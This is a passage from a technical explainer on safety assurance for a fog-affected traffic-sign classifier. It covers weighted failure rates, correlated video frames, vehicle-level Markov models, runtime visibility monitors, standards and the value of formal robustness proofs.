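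probability of misclassification = sum over all cells of (share of inputs in the cell) × (failure rate in the cell)

The same sum works when the cells are bands of weather. The shares in this table are invented to show the arithmetic. The limit for clear air comes from 3,000 clear photographs that the classifier reads correctly, and the limit for moderate fog comes from the 1,000 proofs.

| Visibility | Share of signs passed | Limit on misreading | Contribution |
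|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 m | 98.9% | 0.1% | 0.099% |
| 100 m to 1,000 m | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| Below 100 m | 0.1% | 100%, as there is no evidence | 0.100% |
| All | 100% | | 0.202% |

Without the proofs or any other evidence about moderate fog, its limit would also be 100% and the total would be about 1.2%, six times as high. But extending the proofs from 1,000 signs to three million would lower the total only from 0.202% to 0.199%. Having the car stop relying on the classifier when visibility drops below 100 m would roughly halve the total.

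The same arithmetic applies to retraining. If training for fog lowers the classifier's accuracy in clear air by one percentage point, no improvement in moderate fog can make up for the loss, because that fog affects only 1% of signs. Dong and colleagues saw a similar trade-off on a small wheeled robot that detects five kinds of traffic sign. Training on adversarial images, which was meant to make the detector more robust, lowered its average precision from 0.98 to 0.81, and they concluded that such training can reduce reliability.

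Dong and colleagues use cells much smaller than weather bands. Each cell is a box of pixel values, narrow enough that every picture in it should have the same correct class. They estimate each cell's failure rate mainly by random sampling. In a simple test with points on a square, the classifier's average failure rate over all cells was 0.30%, but weighting the cells by the operational profile raised it to 0.49%. This happened because the classifier's mistakes were concentrated near the boundary between classes, where most of the points also lay.

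They suggest that proofs could supply the failure rates instead, with any part of a cell that a proof doesn't cover counted as failing. This works badly for pixel boxes. For small colour photographs, they use cells with a radius of 0.1. A proof with the common radius of 8/255 covers less than one part in 10^1,500 of such a cell's volume, because the ratio of the two radii is multiplied across 3,072 pixel values. The problem doesn't arise when only a single severity varies. A proof for severities up to 0.36 covers 80% of the range from 0 to 0.45, so at most 20% counts as failing if all severities in the range are equally likely.

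The operational profile is itself an estimate. Dong and colleagues point out that training collections usually contain similar numbers of examples from each class, so they don't show how often each class appears in use. They suggest reweighting the data with expert knowledge or records from similar products, then updating the profile while the system operates.

### Many frames of the same sign

Dong and colleagues' definition also assumes that successive inputs are independent, which isn't true of video frames. A car approaching a sign at 48 km/h with a camera that takes 30 frames per second records about 135 pictures of it between 80 m and 20 m, all in the same light and the same fog.

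How misses are spread across signs matters for a requirement such as detecting a stop sign in 95% of frames. A detector that misses one frame in twenty of every sign is nearly harmless, because the car has many other chances to notice the sign. But a detector that misses every frame of one sign in twenty also meets the requirement on average, and the car then drives past 5% of stop signs without detecting them. A team should therefore also limit the share of signs that the detector misses entirely.

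Extra frames from the same video add little to a sample. A thousand correctly classified frames of 20 signs support an upper limit of about 14% on the share of signs that fail, rather than the 0.3% that a thousand different signs would support.

Haze failures tend to last for several frames because the severity falls gradually as the car gets closer to an object. The small CIFAR-10 network described earlier mistook a truck for an automobile at severities from 0.0723 to 0.15. In 500 m visibility, these severities occur when the truck is between about 27 m and 12 m away. If the error persisted while the truck grew larger in the picture, a car moving at 48 km/h would misclassify the truck for just over a second, or about 33 consecutive frames, so averaging a few frames would not correct the error.

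### From the classifier to the whole vehicle

A misread sign isn't always dangerous, and a few errors in quick succession may matter more than the same number spread over a day. To study this, researchers put the classifier's error rates into a model of the whole vehicle.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, modelled how errors by the TaxiNet network affect an aircraft's taxiing. TaxiNet is a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera pictures. It gets the heading right for 91.25% of bright pictures but only 53.87% of dark ones. For each position and heading of the aircraft, they counted how often the network gave each estimate, separately for bright and dark pictures. They used these frequencies as probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the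 next state depends only on the present one. At each step the model draws an estimate, the controller steers by it and the aircraft moves. The aircraft fails if it drifts too far from the centreline.

The table gives the highest probability of failure over 40 steps when the aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight, with a probability of at least 90%.

| First 20 steps | Last 20 steps | Highest probability of failure |
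|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| All pictures pooled | All pictures pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times the correct rate for a bright day and just over half the correct rate for the dark. A single failure rate for a sign classifier in "fog" could mislead in the same way if it combined results at 800 m and 100 m visibility.

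When the order of conditions is unknown, Watson and colleagues use the same upper bound, e, on the probability of failure in every stretch of the flight. They first check that each stretch leaves the aircraft in a state from which the bound still holds. The probability of failing somewhere in k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ. If e is 1%, this upper bound is about 39% for 50 stretches, so long flights need a very small e.

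Haze proofs could supply some of these probabilities. In the example with 960 proofs out of 1,000, the Markov chain could use 95% as a lower limit on the classifier's accuracy in any fog up to the bound. But the chain draws errors independently at each step, whereas a classifier that misreads a sign tends to keep misreading it, so the result could be too optimistic.

Two other simplifications can make such a model overestimate safety. Its detection rates come from a limited number of test pictures, so the true rates may be lower. It also groups distances into bands and uses one rate for each band. If a detector finds 95% of obstacles at 20 m and 85% at 30 m, a single rate of 90% is too optimistic for a car 30 m away. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which studies a car that brakes automatically for obstacles, replaces each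 rate with a range that allows for both problems. It proves that the resulting safety estimate is cautious with high probability. In the driving simulator CARLA, with the detector YOLO11, the paper's estimates were cautious, while simpler models' estimates were not.

A model built from data in one place may also be wrong in another. To account for this, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) attaches a second probability to the result. Suppose the safety calculation holds whenever the detection rate is between 92% and 97%, and in a new city the detector finds 190 of 200 signs. If every detection rate was equally plausible beforehand, there is now about an 89% chance that the true rate is in that range. The safety case can then state the calculated level of safety with 89% confidence, and more data from the city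 would change that figure.

### Checking the fog while driving

The proofs cover severities only up to 0.45, so the car needs to check that the actual severity is within that limit. This is the case when the sign's distance is at most one fifth of the visibility. In 50 m visibility, for example, the car can rely on the proofs for signs up to 10 m away. A monitor can therefore wait until the car is close enough before it accepts the classifier's answer, provided the car is driving slowly enough to react in the remaining distance.

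The monitor must also allow for errors in the visibility sensor. If the sensor can read 20% too high, the car has to treat a reading of 120 m as 100 m. The sensor measures the air around the car, and the fog may be thicker further ahead.

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis and Operational Design Domain*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) designed a broader monitor for a car that parks itself. It combines measurements such as fog, rain and lighting in a Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain facts affect one another, and keeps updating its estimate of how likely the object detector is to work correctly. Fog is divided into five levels, separated at visibilities of 1,610 m, 805 m, 244 m and 60 m. These levels are more useful than "low" and "high", but still coarse. The proofs cover visibilities down to 100 m, which falls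 inside the level from 60 m to 244 m. A monitor that reports only the level would therefore have to reject the classifier's answers whenever visibility is below 244 m, including between 100 m and 244 m, where the proofs still apply.

They also refine the limits automatically by learning rules from simulated drives, but some of the published rules are implausible. With strong rain, a high sun and a fast car, one rule allows operation when the fog value is below about 2,615 and forbids it above. If that value is the visibility in metres, as in their list of fog levels, the rule lets the car drive in thick fog but not in clear air. A safety engineer should read the learned rules before a car uses them.

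Monitoring also reveals unexpected problems. Paterson and colleagues describe a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, where use in the clinic exposed hazards that the original analysis had missed. For a sign classifier, engineers could log each misread sign and the fog at the time, then compare the log with the 0.3% in claim 1.

### Standards and regulators

The 2023 international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to select and apply formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI systems in road vehicles. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026), Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 guides manufacturers in developing a structured safety argument throughout the system's life. Paterson and colleagues list ISO/PAS 8800 among the guidance that AMLAS has supported.

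Loba and colleagues note that the international rules for automated vehicles require a safety argument for type approval. They warn against collecting evidence first and writing the argument afterwards, because the argument then tends to fit whatever evidence is available. They cite earlier work that links this bias to severe incidents, for instance in aviation. A team that can easily produce haze proofs could make the same mistake and argue in detail about haze while neglecting glare or damaged signs.

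The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the aerospace company Collins Aerospace examined how formal methods could help assure systems that use machine learning. According to EASA, their *IPC Project ForMuLA* concentrated on the agency's objectives for the stability of the learning algorithm and the trained model. EASA later described the project's April 2023 report as being about formal methods that are efficient means of meeting certification objectives. In slides for Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) called formal methods an "anticipated means of compliance" for a set of objectives. The project's test case was a network that estimates how much longer a piece of equipment will last. The project supports the use of proofs in general, but it didn't test them on camera images or fog.

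A later EASA project, MLEAP, studied whether data are representative, how well models generalise to new data and how robust they are. EASA used its first findings in the second issue of its concept paper on AI and planned to use the final report in its rulemaking. These topics belong to different parts of the branch above, since a haze proof bears on robustness but can't show that the photographs are representative. In the United States, NASA (2024) has listed the evidence needed to assure learned components in aircraft.

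Regulators also differ in how they decide what risk is acceptable, and Dong and colleagues describe several of their principles. British practice is to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and the US Food and Drug Administration requires new medical devices to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under the French principle, a team would need to know how often human drivers misread signs in fog before choosing the 0.3% in claim 1.

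### How much weight proofs deserve

Dong and colleagues argue that proving the complete absence of failures is "neither necessary nor realistically achievable". Every practical system has an acceptable level of risk, so they would rather know what proportion of inputs fail. They are probably right that full proofs are out of reach for pixel boxes on large networks, but proofs for haze are often feasible because the query has only one input.

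The claim that proofs are unnecessary is harder to dismiss. In the weather table, moderate fog contributes 0.003% out of a total of 0.202%, and a few thousand tests on real foggy photographs could have given a similar limit for typical fog. Those tests would also have included uneven fog, wet lenses and the camera's processing, all of which the haze formula omits. A team that can gather only one kind of evidence about fog learns more about the risk from real photographs.

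Proofs are more valuable when failures affect many vehicles at once. If thousands of cars use the same network and it misreads a sign in a particular fog, every car that passes in that fog will misread it. An average over all signs and all weather makes this risk look tiny. Random tests can easily miss such a narrow failure, but a verifier that finishes will find it if the sign is in the sample and the formula describes the fog well. Proofs are therefore particularly useful for signs where an error would be most dangerous, such as stop signs at busy junctions. A team can photograph each of those signs, so it doesn't have to rely on sampling to make a claim about them.

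The team can also check the two kinds of evidence against each other. If 1,000 proofs support a failing share of at most 0.3%, a test on 300 real foggy photographs that meet the same conditions should produce about one error at most. Nine errors would mean that the haze formula, the choice of photographs or the software on the car is wrong. The team should then trust the photographs and withdraw claim 1 until it finds the cause.
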